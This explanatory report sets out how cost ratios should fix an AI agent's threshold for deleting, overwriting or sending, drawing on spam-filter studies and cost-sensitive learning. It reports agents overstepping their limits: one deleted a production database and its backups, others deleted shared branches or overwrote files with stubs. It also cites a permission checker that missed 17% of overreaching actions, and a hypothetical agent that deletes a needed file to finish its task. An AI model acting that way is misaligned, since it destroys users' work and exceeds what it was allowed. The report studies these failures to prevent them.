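# Weighing irreversible mistakes when AI agents delete, overwrite or send

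## Two ways an agent can be wrong about acting

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools, which can edit files, run programs, update accounts and send messages. At any step, it can err by acting when it shouldn't or by failing to act when it should. These mistakes are seldom equally harmful. Keeping an unwanted file is a small nuisance, but deleting one that somebody needs may be irreversible. How sure an agent should be before it acts therefore depends partly on how much harm each mistake would do.

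Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to clear the old files out of a team's shared folder. The assistant finds a spreadsheet that nobody has opened for two years. After reading it and looking at what else is in the folder, the assistant estimates a 97% probability that nobody needs the file. It can delete the file or keep it, and either somebody needs the file or nobody does, which makes four possible outcomes. A spam filter faces the same kind of choice with every message. It can block the message or deliver it, and the message is either spam or mail the recipient wants, which people who build filters call "ham".

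| | Nobody needs the file | Somebody needs the file | The message is spam | The message is legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts (deletes the file, blocks the message) | Right: the clutter is gone | Wrong: the team loses a file it needs | Right: the inbox stays clean | Wrong: the recipient loses real mail |
| Holds back (keeps the file, delivers the message) | Wrong: the clutter stays | Right: the file is safe | Wrong: spam reaches the inbox | Right: the mail arrives |

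A 97% probability that a file is clutter may not be enough to justify deleting it. Suppose the assistant is this sure about each of a hundred files, and its estimates are accurate. If it deletes them all, it removes 97 pieces of clutter and destroys three files that somebody needs. If it keeps them all, the clutter remains but nobody loses anything. Whether a tidy folder is worth losing three files depends on what was in them and whether copies exist, and the probability doesn't measure either.

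A single score for accuracy hides the same problem. *Measuring and marketing spam filter accuracy* (Graham-Cumming, 2005) describes a filter that receives 7,000 spam messages and 3,000 legitimate ones. If it lets 70 spam messages through and blocks three legitimate ones, its accuracy is 99.27%. A filter that catches every spam message but blocks 73 legitimate ones also scores 99.27%. Almost anyone would prefer the filter that loses one real message in a thousand to the one that loses nearly one in forty. Graham-Cumming points out that the loss is also easy to overlook, because filters quarantine or delete what they classify as spam and the recipient never sees the message. Spam that gets through is visible in the inbox. The shared folder has the same imbalance, since anyone who opens it can see the clutter, but people notice a missing spreadsheet only when they look for it.

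People tend to forget that rightly doing nothing is a success, because it leaves no trace. *HALO* (2026), in which human annotators judged when AI agents should step in and when they should stay out of the way, gives an idea of how much this restraint can matter. Of two Qwen models compared at the same 201 moments, the more active one stepped in 27 percentage points more often, and annotators found its choices acceptable 14 points more often. Of two Gemini models compared at 623 moments, the more active one stepped in 29 points more often, but its acceptability was 15 points lower. It gained about 6 points from additional interventions that annotators approved of, but lost almost 21 because it showed restraint they approved of less often. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of stepping in more often, but they make it hard to treat readiness to act as good in itself.

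### Terms

Researchers have no settled vocabulary for this subject, including the word "agent". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the AI company's models, says there is no agreed definition and defines an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. This report uses that definition.

An agent can take an action it should not have taken (a *wrongful action*) or fail to take one it should have (a *missed action*). *HALO* makes nearly the same distinction, using the names "Premature-or-Excessive" and "Inaction-or-Insufficient", and *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms false alarms and misses. "Wrongful" describes how the action turned out and does not imply that the agent was reckless. Deleting a file with 97% confidence can be a sensible bet and still destroy the wrong file. Deleting a worthless file can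 also be wrongful if the user never gave permission to touch it.

A *probability estimate* is a figure for how likely an action is to be right, such as the 97% for the spreadsheet. Many agents act or hold back without ever producing one. The *threshold for acting* is the lowest probability at which acting is better than holding back. With the same 97% estimate, the assistant deletes the spreadsheet if the threshold is 95% and keeps it if the threshold is 99%. The threshold should be higher the worse a wrongful action is compared with a missed one, and a short formula calculates it from the ratio of the two harms.

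An *irreversible action* is one whose earlier state nobody can restore with acceptable effort or expense by the time somebody notices the mistake. Whether an action is irreversible therefore depends as much on the surroundings as on the command. If the assistant moves the spreadsheet to a trash folder that empties itself after 30 days, a colleague who notices the file is gone on day 3 can restore it with a click, but one who notices on day 31 may not be able to recover it. A *recoverable action* is a substitute that people can undo. Such substitutes often give a real agent more choices than the table allows. It can move a file to the trash, save a draft without sending it, or write a new version next to the old one. It can also stop and ask.

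### Deleting, overwriting, sending

Deletion is the clearest case, and mistakes often start with a vague request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel copies of a software project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. If the agent had done nothing, the user would still have had some old branches and could have asked again.

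Overwriting is harder to spot than deletion. An assistant told to update a budget may save this year's figures over last year's under the same file name, leaving the folder looking unchanged. If it fails to act, the budget is left with stale figures. In public complaints, overwriting is at least as prominent as deletion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. In 207 of them, somebody had confirmed harm or demonstrated an attack. Of these 207, 44% involved writing to files, such as replacing source files with placeholder stubs or real content with generated data, 39% involved deletion, and the rest involved leaked secrets. People post about what upset them, so these shares are a poor guide to how often agents make each mistake. The reports are more useful for learning what happened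 afterwards. Among cases where the researchers could determine whether the user had recovered, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% ended in permanent loss of some or all of the data.

A sent message is hard to take back because the recipient has a copy, even though sending it destroys nothing on the sender's side. The missed action is a reply that stays in the drafts folder until the customer gives up waiting. Some users already hold messages to a stricter standard than other actions. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health who lets an automatic check approve his agent's actions in every session, but has configured it not to approve Slack messages or emails.

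*Designing for Doubt* (2026) draws a similar distinction between chatbots and agents. A chatbot's mistake produces a misstatement, which somebody can correct, while an agent's mistake produces a changed record or a submitted form. The damage can also spread, because an agent that makes an unverified assumption early on bases later steps on it. If the assistant in the shared folder decides at the start that everything from before 2024 counts as old, it repeats the error with every file, and it may be as confident about the fiftieth as about the first.

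### Three meanings of "false positive"

A false positive is a "yes" that should have been a "no", so its meaning depends on the question. When a spam filter decides whether a message is spam, a false positive is real mail that it blocks. When an agent decides whether to act, a false positive is an action it should not have taken. Many agent products now add a *permission checker*, a separate model or set of rules that allows or blocks each action the agent proposes. The checker decides whether to stop an action, so a false positive is a harmless action that it blocks.

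| System | "Positive" means | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Blocking a message | The filter blocks legitimate mail | The filter delivers spam |
| Agent | Taking an action | Wrongful action | Missed action |
| Permission checker | Blocking an action | Wrongful block: it stops an authorised action | Missed block: it lets an unauthorised action through |

The same mistake can have opposite labels for an agent and its permission checker. Suppose the agent proposes to delete a spreadsheet that a colleague owns and needs, and the checker allows it. The deletion is a false positive for the agent and a false negative for the checker.

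The more serious error also switches from the false positive to the false negative when the rates describe a checker. Anthropic reports that its checker had a false-positive rate of 0.4% on ordinary work by its own employees. This is the share of harmless actions that the checker stopped, and the agent typically has to retry once after such a block. A reader who mistook it for the rate of wrongful actions would be falsely reassured. The false-negative rate is more worrying, because the checker let through 17% of a small set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

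A permission checker is wrong when it misjudges whether an action is authorised, regardless of how useful the action is. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treat an action as authorised only if every target it names belongs to the set that the task allows the agent to change. They measure a "miss rate", the share of out-of-scope actions that the checker approves, and a "false-block rate", the share of authorised actions that it stops. By their standard, deleting a colleague's worthless spreadsheet is out of scope if the request covered only the user's own files.

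Because of this confusion, "false positive" is best kept for spam filters, where its meaning is fixed. From here on, this report calls an agent's errors wrongful actions and missed actions, and a permission checker's errors wrongful blocks and missed blocks.

Error rates are also easy to misread because their denominators differ. Graham-Cumming divides the legitimate messages that a filter blocks by all the legitimate messages it receives. Fu and colleagues define the false-alarm rate as the share of an agent's interventions that were unwanted. On their test GPT-4o, a model from 2024, stepped in on 98% of the occasions when help was welcome, but 52% of its interventions were false alarms. The assistant's 97% is likewise based on the actions it takes. It implies that about three in a hundred such deletions will be wrong, but not what share of the team's needed files will be deleted. If the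 team needed only six files in the folder, three wrongful deletions would remove half of them.

### Why the question is practical now

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected only 3% of these requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. In new sessions on most individual and team plans, an automatic permission checker now reviews actions by default instead.

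People also leave agents alone for longer. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck that an agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. OpenAI was testing a mode in which its coding agent keeps working until somebody puts it "to sleep", according to a Wired report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026). Agents can make mistakes long before anyone checks on them. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* records that one agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds.

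These problems also affect people who aren't programmers. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* covers an office assistant much like the one in the shared folder. It can read, write and permanently delete files in the folders a user connects, and it can run scheduled tasks while the user is away. By default it asks before permanently deleting a file, but that safeguard does not apply when it operates the user's screen directly. Anthropic advises against scheduling tasks that send messages or make purchases.

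Irreversible actions are still a small part of what agents do. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. An AI model classified the calls, and about half came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo.

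## How a cost ratio sets the threshold for acting

The assistant in the shared folder is 97% sure that nobody needs the spreadsheet. Whether it should delete the file depends on which choice has the lower expected cost. Rearranging that comparison gives a threshold for how sure the assistant must be before it deletes the file.

Let p be the probability that acting is right. If a missed action does 1 unit of harm and a wrongful action does λ (lambda) units, then λ is the *cost ratio*, the number of missed actions that are as bad as one wrongful action. We assume for now that a correct choice does no harm.

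- If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p and then pays λ. Its expected cost is (1 − p)λ.
- If the agent holds back, it misses a right action with probability p and then pays 1. Its expected cost is p.

Acting is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p)λ < p

Adding pλ to both sides gives λ < p(1 + λ), and dividing by 1 + λ gives

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the threshold for acting, t. If p equals t exactly, both choices have the same expected cost.

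| Cost ratio λ | Threshold t | Highest acceptable chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 99 | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

Early research on spam filters used a ratio of 999 for filters that delete mail, meaning that destroying a real message was treated as 999 times as bad as letting a spam message through. Raising the ratio from 99 to 999 moves the confidence threshold for acting only from 99% to 99.9%, but it cuts the acceptable error rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%. Few agents can reliably tell whether they are 99% or 99.9% likely to be right.

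It can be easier to think in odds. An agent with λ = 9 needs to expect at least nine right actions for each wrongful one before acting. Doctors often face the opposite imbalance, because missing a disease is worse than treating a healthy person. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) explain in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* that treating everyone whose risk is at least 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. This corresponds to λ = 1/9 and t = 10%.

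Even specialists sometimes make mistakes when converting between the ratio and the threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a language model to answer a test question only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, a formula that converts the threshold back into the ratio. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, but for t = 0.75 the paper lists 2 points where the formula gives 3. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the programming library scikit-learn, has a loan example in which one error is five times as bad as the other. It gives the threshold as 1/5, but the correct figure is 1/6.

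### Two hundred minutes for a spreadsheet

Suppose that rebuilding a needed spreadsheet would take somebody 200 minutes, and that the team would spend 1 minute scrolling past a leftover file. Then λ = 200 and t = 200/201, or about 99.5%. An assistant that is 97% sure that a file is unneeded should leave it alone. Deleting it would waste 0.03 × 200 = 6 minutes on average, while keeping it would waste 0.97 minutes.

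The 200 minutes is a guess, but a rough guess is enough here. At 97%, the two choices break even when λ is 0.97/0.03, or about 32, so the assistant should keep the spreadsheet whether rebuilding it would take 100 minutes or 400. Precision matters more near the threshold. If the assistant were 99.3% sure, it should delete the file at λ = 100 but keep it at λ = 200.

The probability also has to cover everything that could make the action wrong. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) considers a voice assistant that must judge whether somebody was talking to it, who was speaking and what they said. If it is 95% sure of each, the chance that all three are right is about 86%. Similarly, if the assistant in the folder is 97% sure that nobody needs the old budget and 98% sure that this file is the old budget, the chance that deleting it is right is about 95%.

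### Elkan's cost matrix

Right choices can have costs too. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives each of the four outcomes its own entry in a *cost matrix*. He wrote about classifiers, which sort cases into categories, but the matrix carries over directly to an agent:

| | Acting would be right | Acting would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | c₁₁ | c₁₀ |
| Agent holds back | c₀₁ | c₀₀ |

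Elkan's "reasonableness" conditions require the wrong choice to cost more than the right one in each column, so c₁₀ > c₀₀ and c₀₁ > c₁₁. If only one condition holds, the same choice is best at every probability. For example, if the folder sits on an archive drive that nobody browses, a leftover file does no harm, so the assistant gains nothing by deleting, however sure it is that a file is unneeded. If instead every file has a current copy that opens automatically when somebody needs it, a wrongful deletion does no harm, and the assistant may as well delete everything.

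When both conditions hold, comparing the expected costs gives the general threshold, which LMU's *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Munich, derives line by line:

t = (c₁₀ − c₀₀) / [(c₁₀ − c₀₀) + (c₀₁ − c₁₁)]

The probability threshold for acting is the extra harm of acting when the agent should have held back, divided by the sum of that harm and the extra harm of holding back when it should have acted. If right choices cause no harm, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the harm of wrongly acting divided by the harm of wrongly holding back.

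A little time added to each deletion can matter more than it seems to. If somebody spends 0.25 minutes reading a notice about each one, both entries in the top row rise by 0.25. A right deletion then saves only 0.75 minutes, so the effective cost ratio rises from 200 to 267 and the threshold from 99.5% to 99.6%.

A version of the formula also works when holding back means handing the decision to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) assumes that a hand-off costs the same whether or not the agent would have been right, because the person spends the time either way. If an error costs four times as much as a hand-off, the agent should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The simple formula would set the threshold at 80%, because it assumes that holding back costs nothing when the agent would have been wrong.

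Multiplying every entry by the same positive number doesn't change any decisions, so the team can count in minutes or dollars. Adding the same amount to every entry doesn't change them either, because the formula uses only the differences between entries. If the assistant has already spent three minutes reading the spreadsheet, those minutes belong in all four cells and cancel out.

Ling and Sheng (2008) show in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that adding a constant to a single column of the cost matrix doesn't change which choice is best. Each column describes one state of the world, and a loss that will happen in that state whatever the agent does is no reason to prefer either choice. Suppose an administrator is going to wipe the drive tonight and nobody can stop it or copy the files first. The team will lose the needed spreadsheet anyway, so deleting it an hour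 earlier adds almost nothing to the loss.

### Counting from the same starting point

People often go wrong when they fill in the matrix. Elkan's example is a widely used dataset of German loan applicants, which came with these costs:

| | Applicant would default | Applicant would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Bank refuses the loan | 0 | 1 |
| Bank grants the loan | 5 | 0 |

The 5 is the money the bank loses when a borrower defaults, measured from what it has now. The 1 is the profit it gives up when it turns away a good customer, measured from what it could have had. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same amount of money whoever the applicant was, so both entries in the top row should be equal.

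Elkan shows the contradiction by comparing two imaginary banks. The first has one customer of each of the four types. It earns 1 from the loan that is repaid and loses 5 on the loan that defaults, so it ends up 4 worse off. The second lends to four customers who all repay, and ends up 4 better off. Under any consistent accounting, the banks' total costs should differ by 8, but the published matrix gives totals of 6 and 0.

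He recommends counting benefits instead, because the position before the decision is a natural zero. Refusing a loan then gains nothing, whether or not the applicant would repay, while granting one gains 1 if the applicant repays and loses 5 if they default. This correction subtracts 1 from both costs in the "would repay" column, which by Ling and Sheng's argument changes no decision. With either matrix, the bank should refuse anyone whose probability of default is above 1/6.

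The faulty matrix misleads anyone who compares totals between banks with different customers. Decisions go wrong when someone mixes the two methods and counts the same profit twice, as a cost of refusing a loan and as a gain from granting it. The bank would then lend to people whose probability of default is as high as 2/7.

Agents can make the same mistake by counting a saved minute twice. Compared with leaving the folder as it is, keeping a file gains nothing, deleting clutter gains 1 minute and deleting a needed file loses 200 minutes, so the threshold for deleting is still 99.5%. If the assistant counts the minute both as a gain from deleting the file and as a loss from keeping it, the cost ratio falls to 100 and the threshold to 99%.

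A larger error could come from an agent's drive to finish its task. Suppose the assistant treats one leftover file as a failed clean-up and sets the cost of leaving it at 60 minutes, although the user could deal with the file in one minute. The assistant is measuring the cost of holding back against a finished job, but the cost of acting against the folder as it stands. The cost ratio drops to 3.3 and the threshold to 77%, so the assistant deletes the spreadsheet.

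### One command, many thresholds

A wrongful action can also cost far more in one case than in another. When a bank approves a fraudulent card payment, it loses the size of the payment. Elkan illustrates this with the following benefits to the bank for a payment of x dollars:

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bank refuses | +$20 | −$20 |
| Bank approves | −x | +0.02x |

A bank that refuses a payment annoys the customer if the payment was legitimate, but may prevent further fraud and help catch a criminal if it was fraudulent. For a payment of x dollars, the general formula gives t = (x + 20)/(1.02x + 40), where t is the minimum probability of legitimacy at which the bank should approve. The bank should therefore be at least 60% sure that a $10 payment is legitimate, 85% sure for $100 and 96% sure for $1,000. If it is 90% sure that a $100 payment and a $1,000 payment are each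 legitimate, it should approve the first and refuse the second.

Lowering a single threshold can increase earnings, but the best threshold can vary with the size of the payment. The scikit-learn tutorial uses 284,807 card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent, and tests its models on half of them. It assumes a gain of €50 for refusing a fraudulent payment and a loss of €5 for refusing a legitimate one. Approving everything would earn about €221,000, and refusing everything would lose about €698,000. Refusing payments with at least a 50% estimated chance of fraud earned €245,000, and lowering the cut-off to 3% raised this to €249,000. But by Elkan's formula, the bank should refuse a €10 payment once the chance of fraud reaches 8% and a €1,000 payment once it reaches 2.3%, so the 3% cut-off is too strict for small payments and too lenient for large ones.

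The cost ratio λ varies at least as widely among deletions. A build cache is a folder of files that programming tools generate and can regenerate. Suppose that deleting one by mistake wastes 5 minutes on rebuilding and leaving an unneeded one wastes 1 minute. Then λ is 5 and the threshold t is 83%, so an agent that is 97% sure the cache is unneeded should delete it. Now suppose the agent is deciding whether to delete the only copy of a manuscript, which its author would need 300 hours to rewrite. If leaving an unneeded file still wastes 1 minute, λ is 18,000 and t is about 99.994%. At 97%, the expected loss from deleting the manuscript is nine hours' work.

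A fixed 97% threshold for deletions would therefore let the agent destroy the manuscript, while a threshold high enough to protect the manuscript would leave almost every cache in place. The harm from holding back varies too. If the disk is nearly full and keeping an unneeded cache would crash a job that has been running for an hour, the agent should delete the cache even if it is only 8% sure that nobody needs it.

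Costs can also depend on the same things as probabilities. In *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown*, Elkan and Bianca Zadrozny warn that the two are not independent in general. For example, signed contracts and tax records may sit unopened in a shared folder for years, so the files that look most like clutter can be among the worst to lose.

### Estimating first, applying the costs afterwards

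Designers can also try to build the cost ratio into a model's training. A standard classifier treats both errors as equally bad and in effect uses a 50% threshold for acting. Designers can make it more cautious by *rebalancing* the training data, which means giving extra weight to examples of the worse mistake. Elkan proved how much weight this takes, and for λ = 200 each example of a needed file would have to count 200 times.

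Elkan nevertheless advises against rebalancing. Bayesian classifiers model each category separately, so rebalancing changes only their estimate of how common each category is. It has little effect on how decision trees grow, although it can strongly affect how standard methods prune them. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are, estimating the probability, and applying the costs only when making the decision. This also makes the costs easier to change. If the team starts keeping backups, λ falls but the assistant's 97% estimate can stay the same, whereas a model trained for λ = 200 would need retraining.

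Later evidence supports this advice. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used data on 3,369 women with ovarian or nearby tumours, 20% of them malignant, to train models that estimate cancer risk. Models trained on the original data gave accurate probabilities on average. Rebalancing the data made the models overestimate the odds of cancer roughly fourfold, without improving their ability to distinguish malignant tumours from benign ones. The rebalanced models caught more cancers at a 50% cut-off, but lowering the cut-off to 19% on the original models worked about as well.

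*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews a popular rebalancing method that generates artificial examples of the rarer category. In the paper's benchmark, the method made probability estimates worse in 470 of 636 comparisons. The review found good support for it mainly with weaker learning methods that keep the default 50% cut-off. An agent that takes its probabilities from a rebalanced model and then applies a 99.5% threshold also counts the costs twice, so it holds back more often than it should.

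Designers have another reason to keep estimating a probability separate from deciding whether to act: a language model's estimate can shift when it is told the costs. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small models for the probability of events such as a student dropping out. In a fresh conversation, they gave the models the same evidence along with the costs of acting and holding back. When the models answered without reasoning first, their stated probabilities moved by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Yamin and colleagues note that the most capable models are fairly coherent, though imperfect, and that training greatly reduced the small models' errors.

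Another solution is to let ordinary software do the arithmetic. *Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) tested this in a simulated coding task where the true probabilities were known. A language model estimated the probabilities, and a program used them to calculate the choice with the lowest expected loss. The program's decisions were as good with these estimates as with the true probabilities, and better than the model's own.

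An agent that decides for itself when to act has a threshold, even if nobody chose it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models information of varying accuracy and recorded whether they acted or handed the decision over. With no costs stated, some models acted more often than not once the information was about 53% accurate, while others handed over most decisions even when it was almost perfectly accurate. Size and model family didn't predict which models were cautious. Telling one Qwen model that an error cost four times as much as a hand-off raised its share of correct decisions only from 62% to 64%. When it could also reason at length before answering, the share rose to 79%.

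### What the rule assumes

The formula gives the best choice only if the probability is sound, the costs are known, there are just two options and the decision doesn't affect others. Often none of these conditions holds for an agent. Its confidence can be misplaced, and users seldom assign a number to the cost of a mistake. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* points out that people usually know costs only in phrases such as "hard to undo". An agent also often has a third option with a lower expected cost than either acting or holding back, such as moving a file to the trash.

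When a model's probabilities are unreliable, designers can search for the cut-off that would have had the lowest total cost on past cases. According to Ling and Sheng, the model only has to rank the cases correctly for this to work. In scikit-learn's loan example, the formula gives a cut-off of about 17%, but the search gave 2%. On applicants the model hadn't seen, the total cost was 134 with the 2% cut-off, compared with 232 with the default of 50%. However, the search needs many past cases with known outcomes, and when the cost ratio is in the hundreds, the important mistakes are rare.

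The threshold assumes a single decision, which doesn't hold when one choice affects the next. Vatsa and Eiers describe a support agent that has to work out why a customer can't send picture messages. Their simplified example has three possible faults, and the agent must decide which to check first. Across eight past customers, the best order of checks took 21 conversational turns in total, and the other five orders took 22 to 30. The agent has to compare whole sequences of checks to find the best one.

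Even separate deletions can depend on one another. Suppose the folder holds two identical copies of a needed spreadsheet. Deleting either one is harmless as long as the other survives, so an assistant that assesses both files before deleting anything may conclude that both can be deleted. It should reassess the remaining copy after the first deletion, because deleting that one too would mean the full 200-minute loss.

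## What email filters showed about losing real mail

Spam filters have applied this kind of threshold to real decisions since the late 1990s. People receive so much email that researchers could count how often the filters were wrong and read the messages the filters lost.

### Three lost messages at 99.9% confidence

*A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) describes a filter that blocked a message only when it calculated a probability above 99.9% that the message was junk. That threshold treats blocking a legitimate message as 999 times as bad as letting a junk message through. The filter learned from sorted mail how often each word appeared in junk and in legitimate messages, then combined the evidence as if the words occurred independently. But words such as "free" and "money" often appear together, and counting them as separate evidence makes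 the calculated probability too extreme. For this reason, Sahami and colleagues doubted that the probabilities were very accurate, though after examining them they judged 99.9% a reasonable threshold.

Their first test used 1,789 messages from people's mail folders, 1,578 of them junk. The filter trained on the oldest 1,538 and sorted the other 251. The researchers ran it with words alone, then added about 35 phrases such as "be over 21", and finally about 20 other clues, such as whether the sender's address ended in .edu and whether the message arrived at night. Their percentages work out to these counts:

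| Evidence the filter used | Junk it blocked (of 175) | Legitimate mail it blocked (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 165 | 5 |
| Words and phrases | 165 | 4 |
| Words, phrases and other clues | 172 | 0 |

All three versions used the same 99.9% threshold, so the losses stopped because of better evidence. Still, 76 legitimate messages are too few to show that a filter is safe. A filter that loses 4% of real mail has about a 1 in 20 chance of losing none of the 76.

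Saved folders are also an easy test, because people delete much of their legitimate mail after reading it. For a more realistic test, Sahami and colleagues trained the filter on 2,593 messages from one user's previous year and ran it on everything that arrived in the following week. It blocked 36 of 45 junk messages and 3 of 177 legitimate ones. Recall, the share of junk that the filter blocks, fell from 98.3% to 80%. Precision, the share of blocked messages that really are junk, fell from 100% to 92.3%. At a threshold of 99.9%, the filter should have made at most about one mistake in every thousand blocks, but it made three in 39.

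One of the three lost messages was spam that somebody had forwarded to the user with the comment "Check out this spam...". The other two were stories from a news service about hype in the search engine industry. Sahami and colleagues concluded that the user would have lost nothing significant and that the filter was ready for commercial use.

The result is very different under the researchers' own cost ratio, which counts each lost legitimate message as 999 missed junk messages. The filter's three losses and nine missed junk messages total 3,006, compared with 45 for having no filter. The two assessments conflict because the ratio gives every legitimate message the same weight, and these three were worth almost nothing. The researchers knew that only because they went back and read the messages, which would have been impossible if the filter had deleted what it blocked.

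### What happens to a blocked message

Treating a blocked legitimate message as 999 times as bad as a missed spam message makes sense if nobody will ever see the blocked message again. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) tested how much changes if somebody can recover it. Their collection, Ling-Spam, had 2,412 messages from a mailing list for linguists and 481 spam messages that one of the researchers had received. They split it into ten parts and tested a filter like Sahami's on each part after training it on the other nine.

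They set the cost ratio, λ, according to what the filter does with a message it blocks. If the filter deletes the message, λ is 999. The filter could instead return the message and ask the sender to resend it to a private, unfiltered address, with a small riddle, such as naming the capital of France, to keep out automatic replies. Wrongly blocking a message then makes a little extra work for the sender, and they set λ at 9. They set it at 1 if the recipient doesn't care about that extra work. In a companion paper, *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues (2000) also use 1 for a filter that only flags suspected spam and leaves it in the mailbox.

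To compare a filter with having none, they defined the *total cost ratio*:

total cost ratio = S / (λL + M)

S is the number of spam messages that arrive, L is the number of legitimate messages the filter blocks, and M is the number of spam messages it misses. Without a filter, the user deletes all S spam messages by hand. With one, the user deletes only the M that get through, but each of the L blocked messages counts as much as λ deletions. The filter is worth having if the ratio S / (λL + M) is above 1.

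At the 99.9% threshold, the simplest version of the filter blocked 2 legitimate messages and missed about 126 of the 481 spams. If it deletes what it blocks, its total cost ratio is

481 / (999 × 2 + 126) = 481 / 2,124 = 0.23

so the user would be more than four times better off with no filter. At a 90% threshold, the same version also blocked 2 legitimate messages, and it missed about 111 spams. The table gives the total cost of each combination, counted in missed spams. Having no filter costs 481.

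| What the filter does with blocked mail | 90% threshold | 99.9% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes it (λ = 999) | 2,109 | 2,124 |
| Returns it to the sender (λ = 9) | 129 | 144 |

Raising the filter's threshold from 90% to 99.9% saved no legitimate mail and let through 15 more spam messages. Returning mail instead of deleting it reduced the estimated harm by more than 90%, even though the filter made exactly the same mistakes.

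The researchers chose 9 and 999 by judgement, so the size of that saving is partly an assumption, but its direction doesn't depend on the exact numbers. At the stricter threshold, the filter blocked about 355 spams and lost 2 legitimate messages, so it beats having no filter if losing a legitimate message is less than about 178 times as bad as missing a spam. Deleting a stranger's only email could easily be worse than that, but asking the stranger to send it again almost certainly isn't.

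At λ = 999, one version did beat having no filter. It reduced words to their base forms, used 300 of them as evidence, and lost no legitimate mail while missing about 175 spams. The total cost ratio fell below 1 with every other number of words tested, and generally with less training data too. A single lost message was enough to cause this, because it counted as much as 999 missed spams and the whole collection held only 481. The ratio also rose briefly when the filter had very little training data, because it then let nearly everything through. Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that the filter was not safe enough to delete mail, but that it made a stable and useful contribution once a safety net made mistakes less serious.

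Their other experiments gave similar results. A different learning method, which compared each message with similar earlier ones, did better than no filter at nearly every setting with λ = 999, but it did so by blocking only 16% of the spam. *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) used 618 legitimate messages from one researcher's mailbox instead of the linguists' list. The team kept at most five messages per sender, assuming that regular correspondents would soon be in the user's address book and bypass the filter. The best total cost ratio was 0.15 at λ = 999 and 2.83 at λ = 9.

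### When people stop checking the spam folder

*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) applied the caution at a different point, when counting words. Graham, a programmer filtering his own mail, counted every appearance of a word in legitimate messages twice. A word equally common in spam and real mail therefore had a spam probability of one third instead of one half. The doubling halved the odds of spam implied by each word that appeared in both kinds of mail. His filter combined the 15 most telling words in a message, so the doubling could in principle reduce the overall odds of spam by a factor of up to 2¹⁵, or about 33,000. It made no difference for words that had never appeared in his legitimate mail.

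This goes against Elkan's advice to keep the severity of errors out of the probability estimate, but Graham had a practical reason not to rely on the threshold. He set it at 90% and remarked that its position hardly mattered, because few messages scored near the middle. A stricter threshold can save a legitimate message only if that message scores lower than real spam. If the filter wrongly scores it at 99.99%, raising the threshold from 90% to 99.9% doesn't save it. The Ling-Spam results fit this explanation, although the researchers didn't report the scores of the two lost messages.

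Graham also noticed that losing real mail becomes more dangerous as filters improve, because people with very good filters tend to ignore everything the filters catch. The harm of blocking a real message, relative to letting spam through, therefore depends on the reader's habits. Suppose a user checks the spam folder every evening and finds nearly every mistake, so that a wrongly blocked message causes only a few minutes' delay. If the filter improves until it makes a tenth as many mistakes, the user may stop checking and lose the messages that are still wrongly blocked. Total losses could then rise even though the error rate has fallen.

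The rate at which Graham's spam filter lost real mail was hard to estimate. In 2002 it had lost none of about 4,000 legitimate messages, but *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) reports three losses in a single month and five in total, out of about 7,740. Two were newsletters from shops, one was a notice about a delayed order and one was a party reminder. The fifth was an email from somebody in Egypt, typed entirely in capitals. An earlier version of the filter would have let it through, but Graham had recently made the filter treat capitalised words as separate clues, which helped it recognise spam.

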